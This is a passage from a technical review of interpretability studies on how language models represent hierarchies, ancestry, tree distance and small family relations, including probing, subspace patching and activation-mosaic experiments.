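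That gap is hard to interpret because Sakata and colleagues processed the two kinds of data differently. The hierarchical points are concept directions obtained from the inverted maps and scaled to length one, while the nouns are unprocessed activations. The processing alone could make the hierarchical domains resemble each other. The plots are more suggestive, but they show the pattern only in selected examples.

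### A separate map for every level

Sakata and colleagues gave each level its own map from the start, so their scores do not show that a single map would have failed. A single map would probably have trouble, though, because "Osaka is part of" has at least three correct completions (Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia) and an affine map has only one output for Osaka. Specifying the level removes the ambiguity, but the researchers do this themselves by choosing the map, so the method does not show how a model keeps track of depth.

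The maps also do not chain like the matrices for Hinton's family trees, because they start and end at different layers (12 and 21 in Llama 3.1 8B). Their outputs at different levels need not agree. In one example, the maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next. In another, they correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean at one level but classified it as a fish at the next.

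An arrangement like the one in Ravfogel and colleagues' theory, in which Osaka's activation contains a block for each of its ancestors, would fit both these results and Park and colleagues' geometry. The model would then have no general operation for moving up a level. It would not need one for familiar hierarchies, because it can learn all the blocks in training, but it cannot have learned a block for Alice as the grandmother of an invented Carol.

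### Telling relations apart

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) test whether activations show how two given words are related, whereas the studies above test which concept is an item's parent. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into neutral sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal". The four relations are hypernymy, where the second word is more general (dog, animal), hyponymy, where it is more specific (dog, beagle), synonymy and antonymy.

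For each layer they averaged the activations over the whole sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Relation | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 91% | 98% |
| Hyponymy | 80% | 84% |
| Synonymy | 72% | 74% |
| Hypernymy | 66% | 75% |
| Unrelated | 86% | 93% |

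The two smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2, scored much lower. Diera and Scherp call synonymy the hardest relation across models, but in Llama the average for hypernymy was even lower. Cosine similarity could not replace the probe, because in the middle layers it was almost the same for synonyms and antonyms, which the probe could separate.

The "kind of" relation holds in only one direction, so a probe that has learned that direction should score equally well when the two words are swapped and the label is changed to match. Across the three models, swapping them lowered scores by 7 to 9 percentage points for hypernymy and by 24 to 29 points for hyponymy, where the score on Llama fell from 89% to 65%. The probe must therefore rely partly on something other than direction, possibly on whether each word is typically general or specific.

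Diera and Scherp then looked for the features behind the probe's decisions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct each activation by combining a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. In Llama, they picked the 256 features with the largest probe weights for each relation. Adding these features to sentences about unrelated words shifted the probe's choice to the intended relation in a net 66 to 79% of cases. Removing them from sentences that contained the relation changed the probe's choice in 62% of cases for antonymy, 41% for hyponymy, 35% for hypernymy and 24% for synonymy.

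Removing the selected features also weakened the probe's preference for hyponymy about five times as much as its preference for hypernymy. Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly, across many features, and hyponymy more compactly. Removing random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect of removing the selected ones.

All of these effects are changes in the probe's output, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about the model's answers. They chose the features for their large weights in the probe, so a strong effect on the probe partly follows from that choice. The probe's accuracy also depended on the wording of the input. Averaged over layers, it fell by 25 percentage points with a new sentence template and by 17 with the word pair alone.

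## Ancestry, depth and distance in trees given in the prompt, from 2024

A prompt can describe a family tree one link at a time. In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) gave language models lists of sentences such as "Paul is a parent of John" and "John is a parent of Eric", then asked whether one person was an ancestor of another. The prompt doesn't state that Paul is an ancestor of Eric, so the model has to infer it. The model could store the stated links separately and follow them when a question requires it, which experiments from 2026 examine in small families. Or it could give each person a position in activation space that encodes who is above whom, how deep each person is, or how many steps separate two people. Most research on trees has looked for such positions.

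### Descendants inside a cone

Baek and colleagues began with networks small enough to plot. Each network has a trainable vector for every member of the Kennedy family and a predictor that takes two people's vectors and estimates whether one descends from the other. The predictor is an ordinary nonlinear network, so the design does not favour an offset, a matrix or any other geometry.

The networks often arrived at the same arrangement in two dimensions. Each person's descendants lay inside a cone, here a wedge-shaped region with its tip at that person, and one fixed cone worked for everybody. To see how common this was, Baek and colleagues trained 200 networks for each of three families, starting from different random values. They then tested whether a simple cone rule could replace the trained predictor, after fitting a transformation to line up the cones:

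| Family | Networks with every training example right | Of these, at least 99% accurate with the cone rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 123 | 57 |
| Nehru-Gandhi | 199 | 171 |
| Rothschild | 190 | 124 |

The cone is a common solution but apparently not the only one, since the rule fell short for more than half of the successful Kennedy networks. The transformation could also bend the space slightly, which makes the cones easier to line up than they would be with a purely affine map.

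The networks also generalised best with a predictor of intermediate size, just powerful enough to use well-organised vectors. A very small predictor could not fit the training examples, and a very large one memorised them and did badly on new pairs. Linear relational embedding likewise generalised when it had few dimensions.

When Baek and colleagues trained networks on 18 family relations at once, the vectors typically encoded generation and sex. Hinton's 1986 network did not encode sex, but these networks take two people and no relation word as input, so they must encode sex to distinguish mothers from fathers.

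### Why two numbers are enough

Give Paul a second child, Mary, so that he is the parent of John and Mary, and John is the parent of Eric. Now number everyone by walking through the tree from the top, always finishing one branch before starting the next. A walk that visits John's branch before Mary's reaches Paul, John, Eric and Mary in that order. A walk that takes the branches in the opposite order reaches Paul, Mary, John and Eric. Each person's two places in these walks serve as coordinates:

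| Person | First walk | Second walk |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | 1 | 1 |
| John | 2 | 3 |
| Eric | 3 | 4 |
| Mary | 4 | 2 |

One person is another's ancestor exactly when both of the first person's numbers are smaller than the second's. Ancestors come first in both walks because a walk can only reach John's descendants through John. If neither of two people is the other's ancestor, they are on different branches, which the two walks visit in opposite orders. Eric comes before Mary in the first walk and after her in the second, so neither counts as the other's ancestor. A single number would not be enough, because one of any two people would have the smaller number even if they were on different branches.

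On a graph, John's descendants lie above and to the right of him, in the quarter of the plane called his cone. The rule is transitive because if John's numbers are both larger than Paul's and Eric's are both larger than John's, then Eric's are both larger than Paul's. Siblings also keep different positions, whereas a fixed offset would put them at the same point and so cannot represent "has descendant".

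The cone rule that Baek and colleagues used multiplies two graded comparisons. With the signs arranged so that descendants have larger numbers, the estimated probability that person $A$ is an ancestor of person $D$ is

$$p(A, D) = \sigma(x_D - x_A)\,\sigma(y_D - y_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. For Paul and Eric the differences are 2 and 3, which gives 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.84. For John and Mary they are 2 and −1, which gives 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24. Training can make $\sigma$ steeper to separate the cases further.

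A linear probe could read each coordinate from an activation, but whether one person is another's ancestor is not a linear function of their two activations. Suppose Mary has a child, Anna. A linear probe scores each pair by adding a weighted sum of the ancestor's activation to a weighted sum of the descendant's. The correct pairs John–Eric and Mary–Anna then have the same total score as the wrong pairs John–Anna and Mary–Eric, because both totals include John and Mary as ancestors and Eric and Anna as descendants. No threshold can therefore separate the correct pairs from the wrong ones, however many numbers the activations contain. A probe for ancestry needs some way to compare two people, such as the product in the cone rule.

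The cone also does not determine depth or distance. Stretching either axis without changing the order of the people preserves every ancestry relation but changes the distances. In the original four-person tree, John and Mary are at the same depth, but John's coordinates add up to 5 and Mary's to 6. The sum equals a person's depth plus 5, minus the number of their descendants, so recovering John's depth from it requires knowing that he has one descendant.

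Real families are harder because children have two parents. *Trees and circle orders* (Trotter, 2017) describes a 1977 theorem that guarantees three numbers are enough if the direct links form no loops. But any couple with two children forms a loop, from the father to one child, to the mother, to the other child and back to the father. The guarantee therefore does not cover most families, and some may need more than three numbers.

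### From small networks to language models

Baek and colleagues then looked for the same structure in language models. They asked questions of the form "Is Paul an ancestor of Eric?" and took the activation on the last token of the first person's name. Some prompts used a real family, which the model had to remember. Others first described an invented family with the same shape as the Kennedy tree, then asked the question.

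For Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers reduced the activations to their ten directions of greatest variance, fitted a transformation from these into the vector space of a small network, and used that network's predictor to judge the pairs. For the real family, they first left out people the model often got wrong. The activations did better than random vectors for both the remembered real family and the invented one.

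That comparison is a weak test, because random vectors contain no information about the family. A partial signal, such as generation or the order of the names, could beat them without any cone. If a description covers the tree branch by branch, it introduces people in the same order as the first of the two numberings. Dai and colleagues had already found that activations encode the order of items in a prompt, so a model could have one of the two coordinates without having computed who descends from whom.

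The revised version of the study, *Investigating Representation Universality*, tests the idea more directly. It trains a cone probe on questions about families described in the prompt and uses the probe to isolate a "tree-like" subspace of the activations. In five models, patching this subspace affected the answers to related questions, which is much better evidence than a comparison with random vectors. The conclusion is still cautious, because nobody knows what a correct representation of a graph in a language model would look like, so there is nothing to check the subspace against.

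### How subspace patching can mislead

Patching a subspace replaces only part of an activation. To patch a single direction, the researcher replaces the activation's component along that direction with the one from another run and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov et al. (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change a model's answer even if the model does not normally use the direction.

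A two-number activation shows how. Suppose the first number is 1 when Paul is Eric's ancestor and −1 when he is not, but later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0 in ordinary runs. Later layers would answer "yes" if it were positive and "no" if it were negative, but in practice the model gets its answer by another route. A researcher now patches the diagonal direction (1, 1), copying from a "yes" run with activation (1, 0) into a "no" run with activation (−1, 0). The component copied along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), and the remainder of the "no" activation is (−0.5, 0.5). Their sum is

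$$(0.5,\ 0.5) + (-0.5,\ 0.5) = (0,\ 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the model answers "yes". The diagonal passes both of the usual tests, since a probe can read ancestry along it and patching it changes the answer. But one of its components has no effect on the answer, and the other does not vary in normal use. Replacing the whole activation with (1, 0) would have avoided this problem because the second number would have stayed at 0.

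Makelov et al. connect the illusion with an earlier puzzling finding that researchers could successfully edit a fact at places in the model that did not seem to store it. An edit that activates a normally unused pathway would explain this. Makelov et al. do not conclude that subspace patching is unsuitable for interpretability in general. Their success case is a task in which the model has to identify the right person in a sentence with two names. Earlier manual analysis had established where the model computes the relevant information, so they could check the patched subspace against those findings.

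No such analysis exists for family trees. A cone probe is probably less prone to the illusion than a direction chosen because patching it changes the answer, since a number that is always 0 does not help a probe predict ancestry. The illusion is still possible, because the subspace may combine information the model uses with information it doesn't.

### Distance as a count of edges

A different kind of position encodes how many links, or edges, separate two people. One exact solution gives every edge its own axis. Let the first axis stand for the link from Paul to John, the second for John to Eric and the third for Paul to Mary. Starting from Paul, each person gets a 1 for every edge on the way down to them:

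| Person | Position |
|---|---|
| Paul | (0, 0, 0) |
| John | (1, 0, 0) |
| Eric | (1, 1, 0) |
| Mary | (0, 0, 1) |

The difference between Eric's and Mary's coordinates is (1, 1, −1). Its squared length is 3, the number of edges on the route from Eric through John and Paul to Mary. This works for every pair, because the edges shared by two people's paths from Paul cancel out and each remaining edge contributes 1. A person's depth is the sum of their coordinates. This representation needs one dimension per edge, compared with two dimensions in total for ancestry.

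A distance probe looks for an arrangement like this inside a model. It learns a matrix $B$ that projects the activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ of two items into a smaller space, and fits the squared distance there to the number of edges between them:

$$\lVert Bx_i - Bx_j\rVert^2 \approx d(i, j)$$

A distance probe's projection $B$ is linear, but the distance is quadratic in the activations, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes for structural probes for grammar. The paper warns against using much more flexible probes, because if a probe can compute almost anything, a positive result may come from the probe itself. It recommends using a family of probes whose findings do not depend on the coordinates used to write the activations. Distance probes meet this standard for any linear change of coordinates that loses no information, because $B$ can undo it.

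### Probing a route through a tree

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied trees in prompts using a linear probe for depth and a distance probe, which Hewitt and Manning had used in 2019 to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. Each prompt contained a drawing of a binary tree with one or two levels below the root and randomly numbered nodes. The model had to write out either the shortest route between two nodes or a route that visited three nodes in a given order. The 1,000 tasks were split evenly between the two types.

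They took activations from the node numbers in the model's final answer, reduced them to the ten directions of greatest variation, and trained the probes on half of the responses. Three of the six models were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and the other three were older chat models. These are the results at each model's best layer, with five dimensions for the distance probe:

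| Model | Routes exactly right | Distance, mean squared error | Depth, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 23% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 71% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 89% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 3% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 18% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

An error of 0.40 means the probe was typically off by about 0.6 edges. Within each model, the probe's distances were more accurate for correct routes than for partly correct ones. Dawes and colleagues retrained the probes on five separate parts of the data and found similar subspaces each time. Distance probes trained on the small trees also worked well on trees with three or four levels below the root.

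But word order could account for much of this. Consecutive nodes on a route are always neighbours in the tree. If the shortest route is "5 0 3 6", nodes 5 and 6 are three edges apart in the tree and three places apart in the answer. A probe that measured only how many places apart two numbers are would get every distance right on a correct shortest route. It would also work on deeper trees and do worse on wrong answers, in which consecutive numbers need not be neighbours. The control in which Dawes and colleagues shuffled the nodes does not rule this out, because shuffling also removes the match between word order and tree distance.

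Only routes that backtrack can distinguish the two explanations, because they return to the same node later in the text. Dawes and colleagues plot examples of these routes in which the activations still form a recognisable tree, but they chose the examples for their quality. Separate scores for routes with and without backtracking would be more informative.

Depth is less vulnerable to this objection because a route can go up or down, so a node's position in the route does not determine its depth. But the depth results are weaker. The highest correlation in the table, 0.42, corresponds to about 17% of the variation in depth, and on deeper trees the correlation for correct routes was about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can infer distance from how two nodes are related locally, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root.

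The distance probe also differs from the exact construction above. Dawes and colleagues fitted ordinary distance to the number of edges instead of squared distance. That can be exact along a single path but not around a node with three neighbours. Each pair of neighbours is two edges apart, so the central node would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs at once. Some error is therefore unavoidable on routes that visit all three, even if the model's own representation is perfect. (Curved, hyperbolic spaces are an alternative that fits branching trees better.)

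### Removing the hierarchical subspace

To test whether the models use the information the probes found, Dawes and colleagues ablated (removed) part of the activations while the model ran. They removed six dimensions, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe, and had the model answer again. For the 14B reasoning model, they did this at layer 31 on tasks it had originally solved.

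Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six directions along which activations varied most over the whole written response. Removing the six main directions of variation at the node numbers alone lowered accuracy slightly more. Removing the entire activation at that layer reduced accuracy to zero.

The damage shows that the model's output depends on something in this subspace, but it may not be the hierarchy. The probes could only use the ten main directions of variation at the node numbers, so the six dimensions they found make up more than half of that space. Removing them probably also removes information about which number to write next. One of the controls removed a random six-dimensional subspace of the full activation space, which would leave most of this information intact. Removing six random dimensions from within the same ten would have been a fairer comparison.

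Dawes and colleagues compromised on the number of directions they kept. Their probes decoded the tree better with 50 directions than with ten, but removing the 50-direction subspace had much less effect on the model's outputs. Much of the decodable information about the tree is therefore outside the part they tested by ablation.

Dawes and colleagues found weaker structure in mathematical reasoning. They took 400 written solutions to school mathematics problems from each of the two 14B models and had a language model judge which earlier steps each step depended on. These judgements form a graph, which is noisier than a tree given in a prompt. The probe's estimates of distance correlated with distance in this graph at only 0.29 in the reasoning model and 0.26 in the chat model. The correlations for depth were higher, at 0.49 and 0.52, perhaps partly because later steps tend to depend on longer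 chains of earlier ones.

Removing the distance subspace reduced accuracy on previously solved problems by 5.5 percentage points in the reasoning model, compared with 2.8 points for a random subspace. In the chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. The chat model was also more sensitive to removing a random subspace, and Dawes and colleagues interpret the larger effect as a sign that its computation is more fragile, not that it represents hierarchy better.

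In a third test, the 14B reasoning model answered questions about trees, including finding two nodes' common ancestor. The depth probe reached a correlation of 0.91 and the distance probe 0.37. Before the ablation, the model answered 33 of 82 common-ancestor questions correctly. Of those 33 answers, 17 were still right after the ablation, compared with 24 after a random ablation. But 16 wrong answers became right, compared with 11 after the random ablation, so the total stayed at 33. Evidently, removing a depth signal can leave the model's overall accuracy intact even when the signal is very easy to read.

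### Graphs learned from random walks

The prompts in all these tasks state the links explicitly, but a model can also learn a graph from examples. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 experiment by C. F. Park and colleagues in which sixteen unrelated words occupy the squares of a four-by-four grid. The prompt is a long random walk between neighbouring words, and the model has to continue it. After enough steps, Llama-3.1-8B became much better at choosing valid neighbours. When the researchers averaged the activations for each word and plotted them, the words formed a grid.

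In 2026 Arditi argued that local copying is enough, although the plot seems to show that the model has discovered the whole graph. Attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. A model with such heads could give a valid neighbour without representing the grid.

Copying nearby words into activations can also produce a map as a by-product. For example, suppose four words in a row, A, B, C and D, start with vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. If attention adds the average of each word's neighbours to its vector, A's vector becomes A + B, B's becomes B + ½A + ½C, C's becomes C + ½B + ½D, and D's becomes D + C. A's new vector has a dot product of 1.5 with B's, 0.5 with C's and 0 with D's. Similarity now declines with distance along the row, although each word received information only from its immediate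 neighbours.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reproduced the grid result and extended it to other graph shapes. Ransome also removed the subspaces that contain these maps and reports that the representations are causally relevant to predicting neighbours. This makes it less likely that the maps are only a by-product, but it does not show that the model uses them to reason about distant parts of the graph.

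Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested the competing explanations by interleaving walks on the grid with walks on a ring, in which each word has two neighbours. When both graphs used the same sixteen words in equal proportions, plots of the activations showed both shapes, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying local transitions would instead have produced a single blend.

The numerical measure is less convincing than the plots. It compares the distances between neighbours with the overall spread of the words, so it should fall as the graph becomes clearer. For the ring, it rose slightly, from 0.785 early in the prompt to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

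The researchers also paired a grid walk with a ring walk that ended on the same word, patched the last word's activation from the grid run into the ring run, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the word's grid neighbours. In late layers, almost all of the preference transferred, which is close to inevitable because the model computes its prediction from the last word's final activation. The patch also raised the scores of grid neighbours whose links had never appeared in the ring prompt. But the model could have copied those links from the grid prompt before the researchers transferred the activation, so this result does not rule out copying either.

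The steering test is more informative. Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed the average difference between activations in grid and ring prompts and added five times this vector to activations in new ring prompts. The model's preference moved 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. One vector cannot contain a separate copied continuation for each of the sixteen words, so the model probably represents something about which graph the prompt is based on. The vector had much less effect on links the model had not seen, and they conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the graph.

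Grids and rings have no root, and their links run both ways, so a model can learn them without distinguishing ancestors from descendants. In the Paul example, a representation that captured only who is linked to whom, without regard to direction, would put John next to both Paul and Eric but would not show which is his parent.

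## How models store and query a small family, 2026

The smallest family tree with something to infer is a chain of three people, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Beth is the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second. In a preprint from October 2026, Qin and colleagues used such chains to find out what models store while processing the two sentences and what they compute only at the question.

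### Three people and two sentences

Each prompt consists of instructions, two sentences and a question. The instructions in every setting include a direction to answer "Unknown" if the sentences don't determine the answer, and the family prompts also specify that everyone is female. The prompts contain no worked examples, and the researchers did not train the models for the task. Every name is a single token, and extra spaces pad the shorter relation phrases, so activations from one prompt can be inserted at the same positions in another.

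The 14 settings fall into four types that differ in how two relations combine. In a family tree, a daughter's daughter is a granddaughter and a mother's daughter is a sister. In orderings by height, age or location, "taller" followed by "taller" gives "taller", but "taller" followed by "shorter" doesn't determine the order. In signed interactions, two negatives cancel, so a gene that represses a repressor counts as an activator. In equivalence relations, two variables that equal a third also equal each other.

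The 11 models come from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families and range from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Some Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, but Qin and colleagues switched this off. In most settings, inference became reliable above roughly ten billion parameters, and using invented names made little difference.

Qin and colleagues ran every experiment 50 times for each combination of model and setting. They divide each answer's probability by the geometric mean of all the candidate answers' probabilities. If "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" get 80%, 10% and 10%, the geometric mean is 20% and the ratios are 4, 0.5 and 0.5. They report the editing experiments as plots of these ratios. The plots show clearly which answer is most probable, but they give no success rates to compare with those from the earlier work on binding.

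### Mosaic experiments

In a mosaic experiment, the researchers run the model on two or more prompts and record the activations on the two sentences at every layer. They then build a mosaic, taking some tokens' activations from one prompt and some from another. Finally, they give the model a prompt with placeholder sentences, overwrite the activations on those sentences with the mosaic, and let the model process the question normally.

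The keys and values for the sentences come from these activations, so the model has no other source of information about the sentences. Replacing one activation doesn't update the others. If Eve's activation replaces Beth's, the activation on "Carol" still comes from a run in which Carol's mother was Beth.

The model continues its computation from the edited activations, so information that is decodable but unused can't produce a positive result. But the method is informative only when the model can do the task without the edit. Llama-3.1-8B gave irregular results for family trees, as did Gemma-3-27B for some questions about gene networks. Qin and colleagues attribute both to the models' poor performance without edits.

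### Putting Eve in Beth's place

A model might treat stated facts like stored ones and add "has mother Alice" to the activation on "Beth". Qin and colleagues test this by patching in Eve, from the family of Daisy, Eve and Fiona, at the first mention of Beth and leaving the second "Beth" unchanged.

The paper compares the tag with three other accounts of how a model stores the family. The model might store only the word at each position, and interpret the sequence when asked a question. It might store two separate mother-daughter pairs, connected only by the shared name Beth. Or it might store one structure with three roles and attach a name to each, with the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second filling the same role.

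| Account | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Carol's grandmother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag such as "has mother Daisy" | Daisy | No link | Uncertain |
| Position codes | Alice | No link | No link |
| Separate mother-daughter pairs | Alice | No link | No link |
| Roles in one shared structure | Alice | Carol | Alice |
| **Models' answers** | **Alice** | **Carol** | **Alice** |

The position-code and separate-pair accounts make the same predictions because, under both, the model ends up with "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol". The tag account gives no definite prediction about Carol's grandmother because the second "Beth" might carry its own copy of the tag "has mother Alice".

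Only the account with shared roles correctly predicts all three answers. When asked for Eve's mother, Gemma-3-27B answered "Alice" and gave "Daisy" almost no more probability than it did without the edit. When asked for Alice's daughter or Carol's mother, it divided its probability between Beth and Eve. The shared-role account explains this split because Eve had taken over Beth's role at the first mention, while Beth still held it at the second. The pattern was similar in every setting and every model that could do the task.

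The answer "Carol" is the most informative of the three. Eve's activation comes from the Daisy prompt, which doesn't mention Carol, at a point before the text mentions any daughter of Eve's, so it can't contain a link to Carol. The link must come from the later part of the Alice prompt and lead to whoever has Beth's role, not just to the name Beth.

Two further experiments directly tested whether Gemma-3-27B uses token positions to reconstruct the first sentence. In one, Qin and colleagues swapped the activations on the first "Alice" and the first "Beth". Because position again enters only through keys and queries, each name received the other's position. The other experiment tested for position codes that the model might have built into the activations themselves. Qin and colleagues varied the number of spaces before the sentences to record "Alice" at the token position where "Beth" normally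 stands, and vice versa, then combined those activations. If the model relied on token positions, either edit should have made Beth the mother of Alice, but its answers hardly changed.

### A name plus a role

If an activation is the sum of a name part and a role part, adding the same vector to any person's activation should change their role from the top of the family to the bottom. Qin and colleagues estimate this role-swap vector from Daisy's activations in two prompts, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona" and "Fiona has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Daisy". They subtract her activation in the first prompt from her activation in the second, which cancels the name part.

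Suppose that activations had only two numbers:

| Person and role | Name part | Role part | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy, top | (1, 4) | (0, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Daisy, bottom | (1, 4) | (1, −1) | (2, 3) |
| Alice, top | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Carol, bottom | (5, 3) | (1, −1) | (6, 2) |

The role-swap vector is (2, 3) − (1, 5) = (1, −2). Adding it to Alice gives (3, 0), which is her name part plus the role part for the bottom. Subtracting it from Carol gives (5, 4), her name part plus the role part for the top. The model should now answer as if Carol were the grandmother and Alice the granddaughter.

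The test would fail if the model instead marked the bottom role by doubling the name part and the top role by leaving it unchanged. Daisy's activation would then change from (1, 4) at the top to (2, 8) at the bottom, a difference of (1, 4). Adding that difference to Alice's top activation of (2, 1) would give (3, 5), but her bottom activation would be (4, 2).

In most settings and models, the answers changed as the additive account predicts. Each trial used a vector from a single name, whereas Feng and Steinhardt had averaged theirs over 500 samples, so whatever depends on the particular name must be too small to disturb the answer. The experiment tests the sum only through its effect on the answers, so it does not measure how small the name-dependent part is or how much of an activation the two parts of the sum account for.

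The clearest exceptions were the spatial orderings east/west, north/south and ahead/behind. Qin and colleagues suspect that tokens just after a name carry a copy of the information stored on the name. The edit doesn't change those tokens, so the model may have two conflicting versions of the information. The test also can't assess the equivalence settings, because if x equals y and y equals z, exchanging x and z changes no relation.

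### Composed when read or composed when asked

The two sentences imply that Carol is Alice's granddaughter but don't state it. The model could infer this while reading by giving each new person a location relative to everyone before her, as a walker tracks her position by adding up steps. It could also store the two links and combine them only when a question requires it. Qin and colleagues call the first method prospective composition and the second retrospective composition.

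A person's generation can serve as a simple location within a family. In "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", Alice is at 0, Beth at 1 and Carol at 2. In "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", Alice is at 0, Beth at −1 and Carol, who is Alice's sister, at 0. The clause about Beth and Carol is the same in both prompts, so a model that stores links can store the same link between them each time, while a model that stores locations has to put Carol in a different place.

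In the mosaic, everything up to the second "Beth" comes from the prompt in which Beth is Alice's daughter, while the second "has daughter" and "Carol" come from the prompt in which Beth is Alice's mother. Carol should be Alice's granddaughter if the model combines links when asked, but Alice's sister if it has already computed locations. Locations would also contradict the statement in both prompts that Carol is Beth's daughter, because Beth at 1 is not one generation above Carol at 0.

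Across settings and models, the answers generally matched what would be expected if the model combined individual family links when asked a question. This suggests that the model mostly does not depend on a coordinate for Carol's depth in the family tree or her distance from Alice, even if a probe can find one.

The exceptions were clearest in family trees. Qin and colleagues swapped the two prompts, so that Beth was Alice's mother in the original and the transferred part came from the prompt with two daughters. Gemma-3-27B then gave mixed answers. On two of the questions about Alice and Carol that they show, its answers matched the transferred part, as if Carol's activations encoded that she was Alice's granddaughter. On another, its answer matched the original prompt. Llama-3.1-70B also deviated on one question without the swap.

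One explanation is that the transferred tokens contain a copy of the link between Alice and Beth, which the model sometimes uses. But this doesn't explain why Gemma's answer about Carol's mother was also disturbed in the exchanged version, since Beth is Carol's mother in both prompts. A location for Carol explains that disturbance better. Qin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of information may be available, and that nobody knows what makes a model use one or the other.

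Plots of Llama-3.1-70B's activations partly support this. The activations on the word "daughter" in the second sentence varied with both relations in the prompt, while those on the final name seemed to depend mainly on the latest relation. So the model computes something about the whole history, but the plots can't show whether it uses that information.

The instructions might also matter, because the family prompts tell the model to "keep track of who is related to whom as you read" and the prompts for the other settings don't. This could encourage a model to combine relations early in the setting where the exceptions were easiest to find. Running the family prompts without that line would test this. Qin and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is some statistical feature of the training data. They also saw occasional shifts in the ordering settings, but these are hard to interpret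 because the models often fail to answer "Unknown" when they should.

### From names to roles and back

If the model stores the family as roles, it has to find Beth's role before it can answer a question about her. Qin and colleagues propose that, to answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model first uses the name Beth to retrieve the middle role, then follows the link to the top role, and finally uses the top role to retrieve the name Alice.

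Keys, by which the model looks things up, and values, which it gets back, could support both retrievals. Leaving aside normalisation and position, the model computes both by multiplying an activation by a matrix, so the parts of the sum stay separate:

$$k = W_K\,(\text{name part}) + W_K\,(\text{role part}), \qquad v = W_V\,(\text{name part}) + W_V\,(\text{role part})$$

A pair in which $W_K$ keeps the name and $W_V$ keeps the role works as an index from names to roles, and a pair that does the opposite works as an index from roles to names. The name-to-role pairs should operate in earlier layers than the role-to-name pairs, because the model has to find a role before it can convert it back into a name.

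To test the order, Qin and colleagues replaced selected keys and values with their averages over 100 prompts with different names. This removed information about the names but kept what the prompts share, such as the roles.

| Memory | Earlier layers keep names in | Later layers keep names in | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys first | Keys | Values | Preserved |
| Values first | Values | Keys | Lost |

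The boundary was halfway through the layers in the Gemma and Llama models. A halfway boundary did not preserve performance in the Qwen models, so it was moved to two thirds of the way through. Adjusting it after a failure makes the Qwen result a little weaker, though the values-first memory still didn't work with the new boundary.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar account of tasks with abstract rules. It describes two kinds of attention heads. Symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into symbols based on how the tokens relate to each other, and retrieval heads turn symbols back into tokens. In a retrieval head, the keys represent symbols and the values represent tokens, as in a role-to-name pair. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that three heads in the first layer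 of the model it studies behave like symbol abstraction heads.

Qin and colleagues found a more spread-out structure. Starting from the keys-first memory, they removed name information from more and more keys and values, each time choosing those whose removal was expected to harm the answers least. In Gemma-3-27B, performance on questions with a name as the answer did not decline noticeably until only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, still had name information. These were scattered over many layers. The name-to-role pairs were concentrated on the names and the tokens directly after them.

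The numbers vary a good deal between models. These are the sets that preserved most of the performance on yes-or-no questions about families:

| Model | Keys kept | Values kept | Share of all keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 47 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 176 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 616 | 104 | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 104 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 194 | 1 | 4.4% |
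| Qwen3-1.7B | 90 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 456 | 21 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 162 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 237 | 15 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 183 | 30 | 2.1% |

Across settings, the share in Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.7% for neural circuits to 11.4% for gene networks. The highest shares in the two comparisons were for Llama-3.1-8B and gene networks, where the unedited model already did badly.

A yes-or-no question doesn't require the model to produce a name, so few values survive. To check whether Beth's mother is Alice, the model can look up the roles of both names in the question and compare the roles. Removing names from all the values, and from the keys in the later layers, caused no major drop in Gemma-3-27B's performance on such questions.

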